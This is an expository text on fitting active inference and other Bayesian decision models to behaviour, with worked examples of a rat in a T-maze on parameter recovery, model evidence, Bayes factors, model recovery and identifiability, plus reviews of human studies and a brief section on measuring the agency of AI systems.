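Daunizeau and colleagues illustrate the role of experimental design with a task in which people estimate the average of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. The unknowns are how strongly a person expects the average to be near zero and how much the person minds taking another sample. The experimenter records the final estimate and the number of samples.

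Suppose the penalty is the squared error plus d for each new sample, and the noise has a variance of 1. Expecting an average near zero is equivalent to having already seen k samples with an average of zero. The best number of new samples to take is 1/√d − k. A person with k = 1 and d = 0.04 takes four samples, and so does a person with k = 3 and d of about 0.02. An experimenter can't tell them apart by the number of samples alone, but can by also looking at their estimates. If the four samples average 10, the first person's estimate is 40/5, or 8, and the second's is 40/7, or 5.7. If they average 1, the estimates are 0.8 and 0.57, a difference that ordinary sloppiness in reporting could hide. Daunizeau and colleagues likewise conclude that strong signals make the parameters easier to estimate. An experimenter who has the candidate models ready can work out such differences before recruiting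 anyone.

### From individuals to groups

Experimenters often want to know whether two groups of people differ, for example patients and healthy volunteers. They could estimate each person's parameters separately and compare the averages. A hierarchical model does both at once by assuming that each person's parameter varies around the average of their group:

θᵢ = m + δxᵢ + εᵢ

Here m is the average of the first group, xᵢ is 0 for people in the first group and 1 for people in the second, δ is the difference between the groups, and εᵢ is how far person i is from their group's average. People whose choices give little information about their parameters get estimates closer to that average and have less influence on δ.

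### Checking the method on simulated agents

A parameter recovery study tests whether the method can find parameters that are already known. Researchers choose the parameters, simulate an agent that has them, and then fit the model to the simulated choices as though the parameters were unknown. Schwartenbeck and Friston did this with the T-maze. Their agent had preferences of +4, −4 and 0, and it completed 128 trials with the reward placed at random on the left or right.

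The agent inferred its precision γ during the task, starting from a prior with an expected value of 1. A parameter of this prior, β, determined how decisive the agent expected to be. The fitting program received the structure of the maze and the agent's observations and actions, and estimated the agent's preferences and β. It converged after 13 iterations. The estimates were somewhat closer to the prior mean than the true values were, as usually happens with a prior designed to prevent overfitting noise. Schwartenbeck and Friston also varied the number of trials and tracked the uncertainty about β, which is a practical way to decide how long a real experiment should last.

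They then simulated two groups of eight subjects whose values of β differed by 0.25 on average. A simple test on the individual estimates detected the difference (t = 6.6, p < 0.001), and the hierarchical model correctly estimated its size at about 0.25. When they repeated the simulation with no difference between the groups, the analysis gave about 70% probability to a model with no group effects and less than 10% to each model in which the groups differed. A conventional significance test could only have failed to find a difference. Finally, they left out one subject at a time and used the others to predict that subject's group, again accurately.

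These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The difference between the groups was nearly twice the within-group standard deviation, and Schwartenbeck and Friston say they made the effect large on purpose. They also used the same model to generate the choices and to explain them, so the study couldn't show what happens when a subject uses a model the observer hasn't thought of.

Recovery can fail even in these conditions. Nehrer and colleagues simulated ten agents for 300 time steps each and tried to recover α, which controls how strictly an agent takes the action it rates highest. They drew the true values from a distribution with a mean of 8 for the first five agents and 24 for the other five, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. They report that α recovered fairly well and that the estimates captured the difference between the groups. Yet they print only four estimates,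 3.9, 3.0 and 3.4 for the first three agents and 8.9 for the last, and all are far below their group means. Their prior also excluded values above 20, although nearly all the true values in the second group should have been higher than that. Either the printed figures come from a different simulation, or the method ranked the agents correctly but got the size of α wrong.

Nehrer and colleagues themselves give one reason for caution with the parameter α. An agent with a very high α hardly ever deviates from its best action, so raising α further changes nothing an observer could see. They add that fitting may yield values that explain the choices more simply than the true ones do.

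*Fitting the parameters of active inference agents performing in the T-Maze environment*, a tutorial for the Python library pymdp, includes a recovery study of a belief rather than a decision parameter. Ten simulated agents differed in how likely they thought a reward was in the correct arm, with values between 50% and 100%. The true probability was 80%, so most of the agents were wrong about the maze to some extent. Each agent completed 100 blocks of five steps. The correlation between the estimated and true beliefs was 0.906.

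With only ten agents, that correlation is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.64 to 0.98. A correlation also can't detect a consistent error. If every estimate of α in the previous study were half the true value, the correlation would be perfect. This may not matter much when comparing patients with volunteers, but it does when the researcher wants to say what one patient believes. The tutorial also made the problem easier by fixing the strength of the agents' preferences at the correct value, so the program did not have to distinguish doubt about the maze from a weaker preference for the reward.

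### Software

Schwartenbeck and Friston published their routines as part of SPM, a package for the Matlab programming language that neuroscientists also use to analyse brain scans. The routines fit models by variational methods. Nehrer and colleagues introduced a library for the Julia language in January 2025, and wrote that most other packages could simulate active inference agents but not fit them to data. Their library offers both sampling and variational methods, and lets researchers fit active inference models and others, such as reinforcement learning models, to the same choices.

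According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, version 1.0.0 of the library has since gained the same ability to estimate model parameters from recorded observations and actions, again by sampling or by variational methods, and can fit several subjects together. The developers rebuilt the library on JAX, which calculates derivatives automatically. Derivatives show how the likelihood changes when a parameter changes slightly, so a fitting program doesn't have to search blindly. Heins, in *Announcement*, mentions fitting decision models to behaviour as an area where the new version should be especially useful. ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates version 1.0.3 to June 2026.

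In the tutorial, sampling one parameter for each of ten agents took about six minutes, which is fast enough for a laboratory task with a few hidden states. Nehrer and colleagues warn that large models or many agents can make fitting impractical, because active inference agents do more calculation at each step than most models in cognitive science.

### A fit to people's choices

Ostwald and colleagues tested models of this general kind on human data. In one of their tasks, 59 participants saw two striped patches side by side and pressed a button to say which had the higher contrast. Each did 300 trials, and on average they were right 82.7% of the time. Unlike the example of the rat with the cue, this task poses a difficulty for the experimenter, who knows the contrast on the screen but not what the participant saw.

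The model assumes that the participant sees the true contrast difference x plus a constant bias η and random noise with standard deviation σ. From this the participant forms a belief about which patch has the higher contrast, and decides on the more probable side. The action then differs from the decision with probability τ. Because nobody can record what the participant saw, the observer has to average over everything they might have seen. Here the average has an exact formula:

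P(right) = (1 − τ) × Φ((x + η)/σ) + τ × (1 − Φ((x + η)/σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. With a contrast difference of 0.1 in favour of the right patch, σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, an unbiased participant answers "right" with probability 0.67. If the participant's vision is biased towards the right by 0.1, the probability rises to 0.81.

For more complicated models, researchers estimate the likelihood by simulation instead of using the formula. They draw many possible impressions, run the agent on each one and count how often it chooses the action the person took. Ostwald and colleagues point out that drawing only one impression is not enough, because the likelihood then changes every time the program calculates it, even with the same data and parameters. They use the exact formula to check the simulated version.

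They also give practical advice on making the fit meaningful. If the model assumes that the agent knows rewards depend on chance, the experimenter should tell the participants so. Ideally, the same program should run the experiment, simulate participants and calculate the likelihood, so that the task in the model matches the one people did. Before analysing the human data, they tested whether they could recover both the parameters and the correct model from simulated choices.

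The contrast task is a weak test of whether people use a generative model. The participant's belief affects the choice only through which side is more probable, and in this model that depends only on whether the contrast difference they saw was above or below zero. A participant who picked the patch that looked stronger, without calculating any probabilities, would therefore give the same answers. The fit can measure a person's bias, noise and slips, but finding out what they believe requires a task in which different degrees of belief lead to different actions.

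### Phenotyping people and AI systems

Describing individuals by their estimated parameters is called computational phenotyping. In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics. A computational phenotype is less directly observable because it consists of estimates, such as how much a person trusts a cue or how decisive they expect to be. Psychiatrists hope these estimates will distinguish patients whose symptoms look alike but have different causes. Schwartenbeck and Friston chose precision for their example because earlier work had linked it to dopamine and suggested it might help explain psychosis and addiction.

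Some researchers, like Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, trace all differences in behaviour to differences between models, and conclude that an observer can infer only a person's prior beliefs. This lets researchers describe very different disorders in the same terms. But someone who ignores a cue because they are tired will look like someone who distrusts it, unless the observer's model allows for lapses of attention.

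Wilson and colleagues propose extending the practice to AI systems, in order to measure how much agency a system has. They say an agent should act on its own beliefs and desires, its actions should follow rationally from its model of the world, and an observer should be able to trace them back to those internal states. As a measure they suggest empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information the agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next:

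Empowerment = max I(A; O)

Empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information I between the action A and the next observation O, over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. In the small T-maze used by Wilson and colleagues, the agent has three actions. At the start, going left and going right lead to the same mixture of cheese and shocks, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. Once it is stuck in an arm, nothing it does changes what it observes next, and its empowerment is 0. After it has seen the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues treat these cases as intermediate, low and high agency, respectively. They argue that designers can control a system with low agency only from outside, but need to influence the preferences of a highly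 agentic one.

In this example, Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand and calculated its empowerment at different points in the maze, rather than estimating anything from its behaviour. All three figures are for one agent at different moments, so they describe its situation more than its character. They also depend on how the modeller defines observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in pymdp's standard version of the maze, where the agent also observes its own position, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

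Phenotyping an AI system from its behaviour would mean running the five steps on a record of what it did. *As One and Many*, which fits active inference models to the behaviour of whole groups as if each were a single agent, lists the conditions for this kind of fit. The observer must be able to specify what the agent observed and did at each moment, have at least one suitable form of model to try, and study behaviour that differs from one candidate to another. The first condition is easier to meet for a software agent with complete logs than for a person, but the second is harder because there is no ready-made short list of hidden states for a language model that books flights or writes programs.

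## How is one candidate model preferred to another?

The standard way to compare candidate models is by their model evidence rather than their best fit, because a model with more adjustable parameters almost always fits better. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) give the extreme case of a model with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person did. This model fits perfectly but predicts nothing about any other situation.

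### Model evidence

The evidence for a model M is the probability that M gives to the agent's actions a before the observer has adjusted any parameters. It is the likelihood of the behaviour, averaged over the parameters θ as weighted by their prior:

P(a | M) = ∫ P(a | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

Consider again the rat that followed the cue on 17 trials out of 20. Two candidates from the previous section have no free parameters, so their log evidence is just their log-likelihood. It is −13.86 for a rat that ignores the cue, and −8.48 for one that trusts the cue 90% of the time, which fixes the probability of following it at 0.832. In a third, the rat follows the cue with some unknown probability q, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. At its best value, q = 0.85, this free model has a log-likelihood of −8.45, slightly better than the fixed one. But its evidence also averages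 over all the values that fit badly:

∫₀¹ q¹⁷ (1 − q)³ dq = 17! × 3! / 21! = 1/23,940

The free model's log evidence is −10.08. The ratio of two models' evidence is called a Bayes factor. The fixed model's evidence is about 218 times that of the model in which the rat ignores the cue, and about 5 times that of the free model. If the observer thought all three equally plausible at the start, the fixed model now has a probability of 83%, the free model 17% and the model that ignores the cue 0.4%. By a common convention, a difference of 3 in log evidence (a factor of 20) is strong, so the choices are strong evidence against the model that ignores the cue but only mild evidence against the free model. These results assume that the observer settled on 0.832 before seeing the choices. Picking it afterwards would mean fitting a parameter without counting it.

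### Why flexibility costs evidence

A model's probabilities for everything an agent might do must add up to 1. The free model gives the same probability, 4.8%, to each possible number of trials on which the rat follows the cue, from 0 to 20. The fixed model puts 94% of its probability on totals from 14 to 19, and gives 17 a probability of 23.7%. If the rat had followed the cue only ten times, that result would have been about 90 times as probable under the free model as under the fixed model.

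The same cost appears when we split the log evidence into two terms. By Bayes' rule, P(a | M) equals P(a | θ, M) P(θ | M) / P(θ | a, M) for every value of θ. Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives:

ln P(a | M) = E[ ln P(a | θ, M) ] − E[ ln P(θ | a, M) − ln P(θ | M) ]

The first term is the accuracy, or how well the model fits on average across the parameter values that remain plausible. The second is the complexity, or how far the data have moved the observer from the prior. For the free model, the accuracy is −8.93 and the complexity is 1.15, and subtracting the second from the first gives −10.08. The fixed model has no parameters to adjust, so its complexity is zero. Da Costa and colleagues describe a good explanation as one that accounts for the data accurately while moving as little as possible from prior to posterior.

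A parameter that has no effect on behaviour stays at its prior and adds nothing to complexity in this sense, so complexity is not a count of parameters. In this example, a model with one parameter per choice would have 20 parameters and would fit the data perfectly. If each parameter is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the model's log evidence is −13.86, the same as for the rat that ignores the cue, because before it is fitted the model gives either action a probability of one half on every trial.

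The result depends on the prior. If the observer had assumed that q lies between 0.5 and 1, the evidence for the free model would have doubled, and the fixed model would have been preferred by a factor of only 2.5. No prior is neutral. Even a flat prior on how much the rat trusts the cue rules out any rat that follows the cue more than 88% of the time, under the softmax rule from the previous section. *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* makes the same point about priors that researchers call uninformative, and recommends checking what behaviour a prior implies.

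### The agent's evidence and the observer's evidence

Da Costa and colleagues describe both an agent maximising the evidence for its model of the world and an observer maximising the evidence for a model of the agent. Daunizeau and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the agent's free energy with the observer's.

The two kinds of evidence can rank the same assumptions in opposite orders. Suppose the cue was right on only 10 of the 20 trials, but the rat never revised its opinion of the cue and followed it 17 times. "The cue is worthless" is then about 27,000 times better than "the cue is right 90% of the time" as an account of what the rat saw. But the 90% assumption is 218 times better as an account of what the rat did, so an observer should choose it.

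Some simulated agents also compare models themselves. The agent in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) seeks out observations that distinguish between its hypotheses, and commits to a simpler model once the log odds in its favour pass a threshold. In one case, the chosen model was at least e¹⁶ (nearly nine million) times more likely than the alternatives. An observer can't assume that one model covers such an agent's whole record, because the agent changes models partway through.

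### Approximations and where they fail

The integral for the evidence rarely has an exact solution. The simplest approximations use only the best fit and the number of parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L̂

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L̂

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of trials and L̂ is the likelihood at the best-fitting values. Lower scores on the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are better, and researchers use −AIC/2 and −BIC/2 as estimates of log evidence. For each parameter, −AIC/2 subtracts 1 from ln L̂ and −BIC/2 subtracts ½ ln n, which is more than 1 when there are eight or more trials.

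The Laplace approximation also takes account of how precisely the data determine the parameters. It replaces the posterior with a bell curve around its peak θ̂:

ln P(a | M) ≈ ln P(a | θ̂, M) + ln P(θ̂ | M) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |H|

H is the matrix of curvatures at the peak. A sharp peak means a large |H| and therefore less evidence. The table compares the three approximations with the exact log evidence in the cue example.

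| Model | Exact | −AIC/2 | −BIC/2 | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.832 | −8.48 | −8.48 | −8.48 | −8.48 |
| Free choice probability | −10.08 | −9.45 | −9.95 | −10.06 |
| One parameter per choice | −13.86 | −20.00 | −29.96 | +18.38 |

For the free model, BIC and Laplace are close, while AIC makes the fixed model's advantage 2.7 instead of 5. All three fail in the last row. AIC and BIC subtract far too much, because each parameter affects only a single trial. Laplace gives a positive logarithm, which would mean a probability above 1. This happens because the best value of every parameter is at the edge of its range, where a bell curve fits the posterior poorly. Writing the parameters as log odds removes the edge and gives a more reasonable −15.76.

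The Laplace approximation also fails if the posterior has several peaks. Wilson and Collins show that even in a two-parameter model of learning and working memory, a search can stop at different local peaks depending on where it starts. They advise repeating the search from many random starting points until the best result stops improving.

The observer's negative variational free energy is a lower bound on the log evidence. In the cue example, the bound can reach −10.08, but an observer who left the approximation at the flat prior would get −20. The gap between the bound and the log evidence is usually unknown, and if it is larger for one model than for another, the wrong model may score higher.

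The most direct way to estimate the evidence by sampling is to draw parameters from the prior and average the likelihood, which gives the right answer with enough draws. For the free model, about three draws in ten fall in the range that contains 95% of the posterior. With ten such parameters, only about six in a million would, so the average would depend on those few draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo mostly samples plausible parameter values, but these samples do not directly give the evidence.

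Researchers can avoid the integral by testing how well a fitted model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Wilson and Collins note that this is not always possible, because there may be too little data or the choices may depend on one another, as they do when someone is learning.

### Scoring simpler models from one fit

Bayesian model reduction calculates the evidence for a simpler model without fitting it. The simpler model must have the same likelihood as the full one and differ only in its prior. Da Costa and colleagues write v for the parameters, o for the data and a tilde for the reduced model. In the observer's case, the data are the agent's actions. Bayes' rule holds for both models:

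P(o | v) P(v) = P(v | o) P(o)

P(o | v) P̃(v) = P̃(v | o) P̃(o)

Dividing the second line by the first removes the likelihood:

P̃(v) / P(v) = P̃(v | o) P̃(o) / [ P(v | o) P(o) ]

Multiply both sides by P(v | o) and integrate over v. Since P̃(v | o) integrates to 1, the right-hand side becomes P̃(o)/P(o), and so:

ln P̃(o) − ln P(o) = ln E[ P̃(v) / P(v) ]

The average is over the full model's posterior. We can check this on the rat by treating the free model as the full one and narrowing its prior to the interval from 0.827 to 0.837. The new prior is 100 times as dense as the old one inside the interval and zero elsewhere. Since 4.98% of the full posterior's probability lies in the interval, the average is 100 × 0.0498, or 4.98. This matches the factor of 5 between the fixed model and the free one. Narrowing the prior around 0.5 in the same way gives 1/44, which matches a direct comparison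 of the free model with the model of a rat that ignores the cue.

With larger models, the observer has to use an approximate posterior, and the result is least reliable for reduced models far from that posterior's centre. If we replace the rat's posterior with the Laplace bell curve, the first factor is still 4.9, but the second becomes about 1/3,000. The method can also only remove parts of the full model, not add them. Da Costa and colleagues are mainly interested in it as something agents might do. They compare it to the weakening of connections between neurons during sleep, and mention simulations in which an agent that simplifies its model after each trial avoids becoming overconfident.

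### When people use different models

In a study of many people, the observer has a log evidence for each model and each person. Summing these across people assumes that everyone uses the same model. Suppose the log evidence is higher for model A by 2 in each of nine people, and higher for model B by 30 in a tenth. The tenth person outweighs the other nine, so the totals favour B by 12, a Bayes factor of more than 160,000.

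Random-effects model selection allows different people to use different models. It assumes that each model has an unknown frequency in the population and that each person's model is a random draw from that population. The usual algorithm estimates how likely each person is to use each model, adds these probabilities across people to update the frequencies, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In the example, it estimates that about 81% of people use A. The exceedance probability, which is the probability that A is more common than B, is about 0.99.

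An apparent difference in frequency can arise by chance, so researchers often report a protected exceedance probability (PXP):

PXP = (1 − BOR) × XP + BOR / K

XP is the ordinary exceedance probability, and K is the number of models. BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the probability that all the models are equally common. *Writing Increases Precision-Weighted Inference of Conceptual Organization* reports a BOR of 0.08 and a protected exceedance probability of 0.95 in a comparison of two models.

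A model with a high protected exceedance probability is probably the most common of those compared, but it may still describe only a minority of people. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* compares a Bayesian learner with three other models in two tasks. In the first block of one task, the Bayesian learner had a protected exceedance probability of 0.996 but an estimated frequency of only 45%. It was almost certainly the most common of the four models, though more than half of the participants probably used a different one. In the first block of the other task, a model with no learning ranked first, with a frequency of 41%, and the Bayesian learner ranked above it in the second block. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* usefully reports model frequencies, as a measure of effect size, alongside the protected exceedance probabilities.

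### Model recovery

Model recovery applies the idea of parameter recovery to model comparison. Researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each simulated dataset and count how often each one wins. These counts form a confusion matrix, with the model that produced the data in the rows and the winning model in the columns.

We can calculate the matrix exactly for the three models of the rat. Each rat simulated from the free model has its own q, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 20 trials, the fixed model wins if the rat follows the cue 14 to 19 times, the model that ignores the cue wins if the rat follows it 7 to 13 times, and the free model wins otherwise.

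| Model that produced the data | "Ignores the cue" wins | "Fixed at 0.832" wins | "Free" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Fixed at 0.832 | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| Free choice probability | 33% | 29% | 38% |

The comparison usually identifies the two simple models but misses the free model most of the time. A rat that happens to have q = 0.8 behaves much like the fixed model, so these misses are not a fault in the evidence. But they mean that a preference for a simple model is weak grounds for ruling out a flexible one that contains it.

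*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry among three active inference models, called M1, M2 and M3. M3 won on data from M3, but M1, the simplest, won on data from both M1 and M2. The paper presents this as a sign that the method rightly prefers simpler models. But the method also failed to recover M2, so an experimenter who got the same result from an animal couldn't tell whether it was using M1 or M2. The test was also small, with five runs for each model. More encouragingly, none of the three models fitted the behaviour of two standard reinforcement learning agents well, so these models can't imitate every kind of behaviour.

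### Checking the winner by simulation

The best model in a comparison may still be wrong in an obvious way. Suppose the rat followed the cue on its first 17 trials and went against it on the last three. The evidence for each of our three models stays the same, because none of them takes the order of trials into account, and the fixed model still beats the other two by factors of 218 and 5. But among simulations of the fixed model with three deviations in 20 trials, only one in 1,140 would have all three at the end. Something changed during the session, and none of the three models allows for that.

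Wilson and Collins advise researchers to start simulating their models before they run the experiment. In a slot-machine task, for example, researchers can plot how often each simulated player repeats a choice after a win and after a loss. If all the candidate models produce the same pattern, the experiment needs a better design. Citing Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), they write that telling models apart by qualitative patterns is always preferable to comparing scores, though it isn't always possible. After fitting, researchers can simulate the winning model with each person's estimated parameters and look for the same patterns in the human data.

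This check also detects models, such as Centaur, that predict each choice well from a person's real history but do much worse when they generate each choice from their own earlier ones.

### A test with reaction times

*Observing the Observer (II)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) used model evidence to test whether people assumed that the world was changing. Volunteers heard one of two tones and then saw a face or a house, which they had to identify as quickly as possible. Each tone predicted the picture with a probability that changed every 28 to 40 trials. The experimenters had told the volunteers that the relationship would change, but not when or by how much.

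The researchers compared two perceptual models. In the static model, a person assumes that the link between tone and picture is constant, so each new trial changes their belief less than the one before. In the dynamic model, the person assumes that the link drifts, and so gives more weight to recent trials. Both had the same response model, in which people balance avoiding errors against avoiding delays. The task instructions were consistent only with the dynamic model, so the researchers could check whether the method selected it.

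They first simulated 50 experiments of 100 trials with each model, at three levels of noise. Model comparison always favoured the dynamic model when it had generated the data, and nearly always favoured the static model when that had. At the highest noise level, which was similar to that of the human data, the average difference in log evidence in favour of the true model was 28.6 for the dynamic model and 1.86 for the static one. The static model is a special case of the dynamic model with no drift, so the dynamic model can reproduce the static model's behaviour, but the static model cannot always reproduce the dynamic model's. The more flexible model is therefore easier to identify here, whereas in the cue example it was harder.

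The human data came from 19 people, and the researchers analysed the two tones separately. For 13 people, the difference in log evidence reached the threshold of 3 for at least one tone, and for 12 of them it favoured the dynamic model. The results were consistent across the two tones for 10 of the 13. A random-effects analysis of the whole group also favoured the dynamic model. This is good evidence that the method can detect an assumption people had reason to make. Six people remained unclassified, and some of them may have used the static model, since the average margin for static users in the noisy simulations was below 3.

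Comparing averages would miss a difference between two of the participants. Their reaction times had almost identical distributions, but the order of fast and slow responses led to different estimates of their beliefs. One assumed a much more stable world than the other and averaged over more past trials.

The dynamic model predicted individual reaction times poorly. Daunizeau and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against the model, because the fit looked just as poor in simulations where the model was correct and the method recovered the parameters accurately. Random noise in people's movements limits how well any model can fit. A poor fit caused by noise differs from a missed pattern, such as the rat's three deviations at the end. The analysis left out trials on which people misidentified the picture, although the response model makes predictions about those errors.

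### Active inference against reinforcement learning

Several recent studies have compared active inference with reinforcement learning as accounts of human choice. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) reanalysed four public datasets. In the two-step task, a person first chooses between two options. One option leads to the first of two places 70% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, and the other option has the reverse odds. The person then makes another choice and may receive a reward, with probabilities that drift over time. In one dataset, participants instead tried to avoid electric shocks to themselves or to someone else.

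Gijsen and colleagues compared active inference with a hybrid reinforcement learning model, the standard model for this task. The hybrid model combines a habit of repeating whatever led to reward with planning based on where each first choice usually leads. The active inference model tracks full probability distributions for the rewards and adds a value for learning about them. They tested four versions of the active inference model, each with a different account of how people learn and forget. The table gives the expected probability that some version of active inference describes a given person better than the hybrid model does.

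| Dataset | People | Using AIC | Using BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

The active inference model won clearly on the two smallest datasets, which came from experiments with especially thorough instructions. On the other two, the winner depended on the approximation. In simulations, the hybrid model underestimated how much people planned in the first two datasets. The active inference model did better there, but reproduced only part of people's tendency to switch to the less familiar option. On the other two datasets, the active inference model missed a simple effect of reward that the hybrid model reproduced.

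The better fit of active inference in this comparison does not necessarily support expected free energy, because the models also differ in how they learn. Gijsen and colleagues think that learning with probability distributions contributed to the better fits, and found that only about half of the participants were sensitive to information gain. Comparing active inference with a reinforcement learning model that uses the same learning rule would separate the two explanations.

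Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, reanalysed the Magic Carpet data, modelling reaction times as well as choices. They added a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence for an option builds up until it reaches a boundary, to both the active inference and hybrid models. Across the 23 participants left after one exclusion, active inference was again the better-supported model, with an expected probability of 0.90 by AIC and 0.88 by BIC. Of its four versions, the full model had the most support by AIC, with a protected exceedance probability of 0.97, while by BIC most of the support was divided between two simpler versions, with 0.63 and 0.29.

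Their confusion matrix helps explain the disagreement. The comparison always identified the hybrid model correctly, but it often misidentified the full active inference model as one of the two simpler versions. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues therefore chose the full model for their main analysis and repeated the analysis with the others. This is a reasonable precaution, but the matrix shows only that the full model could have produced the data even when a simpler one wins. The data support active inference over the hybrid model much more strongly than they support any account of how the participants learned.

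The winning model also failed part of the simulation check. It predicts that people respond faster when one option is clearly better than the other. They did at the second choice, but hardly at all at the first. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues suspect that people were already deciding during the gap of more than three seconds before each trial, and propose shortening the gap to test this.

A larger study, *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Hakimi, Chou and colleagues, 2024), compared eight active inference models with seven reinforcement learning models. Its 443 participants, most of whom had depression or a substance use disorder, chose repeatedly among three options with unknown chances of reward. An active inference model ranked first with a protected exceedance probability of 1, which is about as certain as this method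 allows. However, that model correctly predicted only 67.43% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, also favoured active inference, using BIC to compare models of 25 participants' behaviour. People chose between a path that always yielded six apples and a risky one, and could pay an apple to learn whether the risky path was in a good or a bad state. They nearly always paid. Zhang and colleagues see this as a desire for information that active inference captures well, but a person who cared only about the reward would also pay, as with the cue in the T-maze. Once people have learned that the risky path yields 9.6 apples on average in the good state and 2.4 in the bad one, paying and then picking the better path yields 6.8 apples on average after subtracting the apple paid,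 compared with 6 without paying. People also occasionally took the risky path late in the experiment even when they knew it was in the bad state. This behaviour is more telling, and the winning model did not reproduce it.

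## Can behaviour alone show which model an agent uses?

Behaviour alone cannot single out an agent's model, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same choices. How far an observer can narrow down these combinations depends on the experiment's design and on what the observer assumes. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of parameters. In *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, Spektor and Kellen (2018) distinguish identifiability from the harder condition that researchers can recover the parameters from a reasonable amount of data.

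### The complete class theorem

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. According to the complete class theorem, as Daunizeau and colleagues state it, every admissible rule is the best possible rule for at least one combination of beliefs and loss function. An observer can therefore always find a Bayesian explanation of admissible behaviour, so finding one is no evidence that the agent uses Bayes' rule. Daunizeau and colleagues add that the combination is never unique.

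Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, show where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose an agent receives a noisy measurement x of a hidden state s and reports an estimate ŝ. The best estimate is the one that minimises

∫ P(x | s) × P(s) × ℓ(ŝ, s) ds

The agent's estimate depends on the likelihood, the prior and the loss only through their product. If we multiply them respectively by positive functions φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and φ₃(s) whose product is the same for every s, the agent's estimate for each measurement does not change.

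In the T-maze, for example, one rat might think the reward is equally likely to be in either arm, but mind missing it more on the left (a loss of 2) than on the right (a loss of 1). Another might expect the reward on the left with probability 2/3 and mind missing it equally in either arm (a loss of 1.5). For both rats, going right has an expected loss of 1 and going left an expected loss of 0.5. A cue changes the ratio of these losses in the same way for both, so they prefer the same arm whatever cue they see.

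The two rats behave exactly alike only if they always take the better arm. Under the softmax rule with γ = 1, both go left with probability 0.622 before any cue. After a cue that points left and is correct 90% of the time, the rat that started with even odds goes left with probability 0.846, and the rat that expected the reward on the left does so with probability 0.793. An agent's mistakes can therefore help an observer separate its beliefs from its preferences, if the observer has the right rule for how mistakes arise.

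Acerbi and colleagues list several ways to reduce the ambiguity. The observer can derive the likelihood from a theory of sensory noise, assume that participants adopt the payoffs the experimenter has set, or measure one of the components in a separate experiment or condition.

### Two rats that follow the cue equally often

In the cue example from earlier sections, a rat follows the cue with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2(2p − 1)c)), where p is how far it trusts the cue and c is the value it places on the reward. A trusting rat with p = 0.9 and c = 1 and a hungry rat with p = 0.7 and c = 2 both follow the cue with probability 0.832, because (2p − 1)c is 0.8 in both cases. An observer who saw only their responses to single cues could not tell the two rats apart, however many responses they saw.

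Now suppose each rat sees two independent cues that agree. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 0.988 for the trusting rat and 0.845 for the hungry one. The extra cue makes little difference to the trusting rat, which was already almost certain. The hungry rat's confidence rises more, and it also has more to gain by acting on that confidence. The table compares possible experiments. Its last column gives the average number of trials needed to reach a log-likelihood difference of 3, first if the trusting rat produced the data and then if the hungry rat did.

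| Experiment | Trusting rat | Hungry rat | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 0.832 | 0.832 | Never enough |
| One cue, reward doubled | 0.961 | 0.961 | Never enough |
| Two cues that agree | 0.876 | 0.940 | 103 or 129 |
| Three cues that agree | 0.880 | 0.968 | 40 or 60 |

Doubling the reward changes both rats' behaviour equally, so it can't distinguish the competing explanations. A useful manipulation has to change behaviour differently under each explanation. Even with the extra cues, the observer can't separate the value of the reward from the precision γ, since the two are always multiplied together. The method also assumes that the rats treat the cues as independent. A hungry rat that regarded the second cue as a repeat of the first would stay at 0.832, and the observer would misjudge both its trust and its hunger.

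The trial counts come from a calculation that Acerbi and colleagues recommend for testing an experiment before running it. If the true model is M* and the observer is considering M, the expected advantage of M* in log-likelihood after N trials is

N × Σᵢ Pᵢ × D(M* ‖ M, i)

Pᵢ is the proportion of trials on which the experimenter presents stimulus i. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions for that stimulus differ. With one cue, D is zero. With two cues that agree, it is 0.029 nats per trial if the rat is actually the trusting one.

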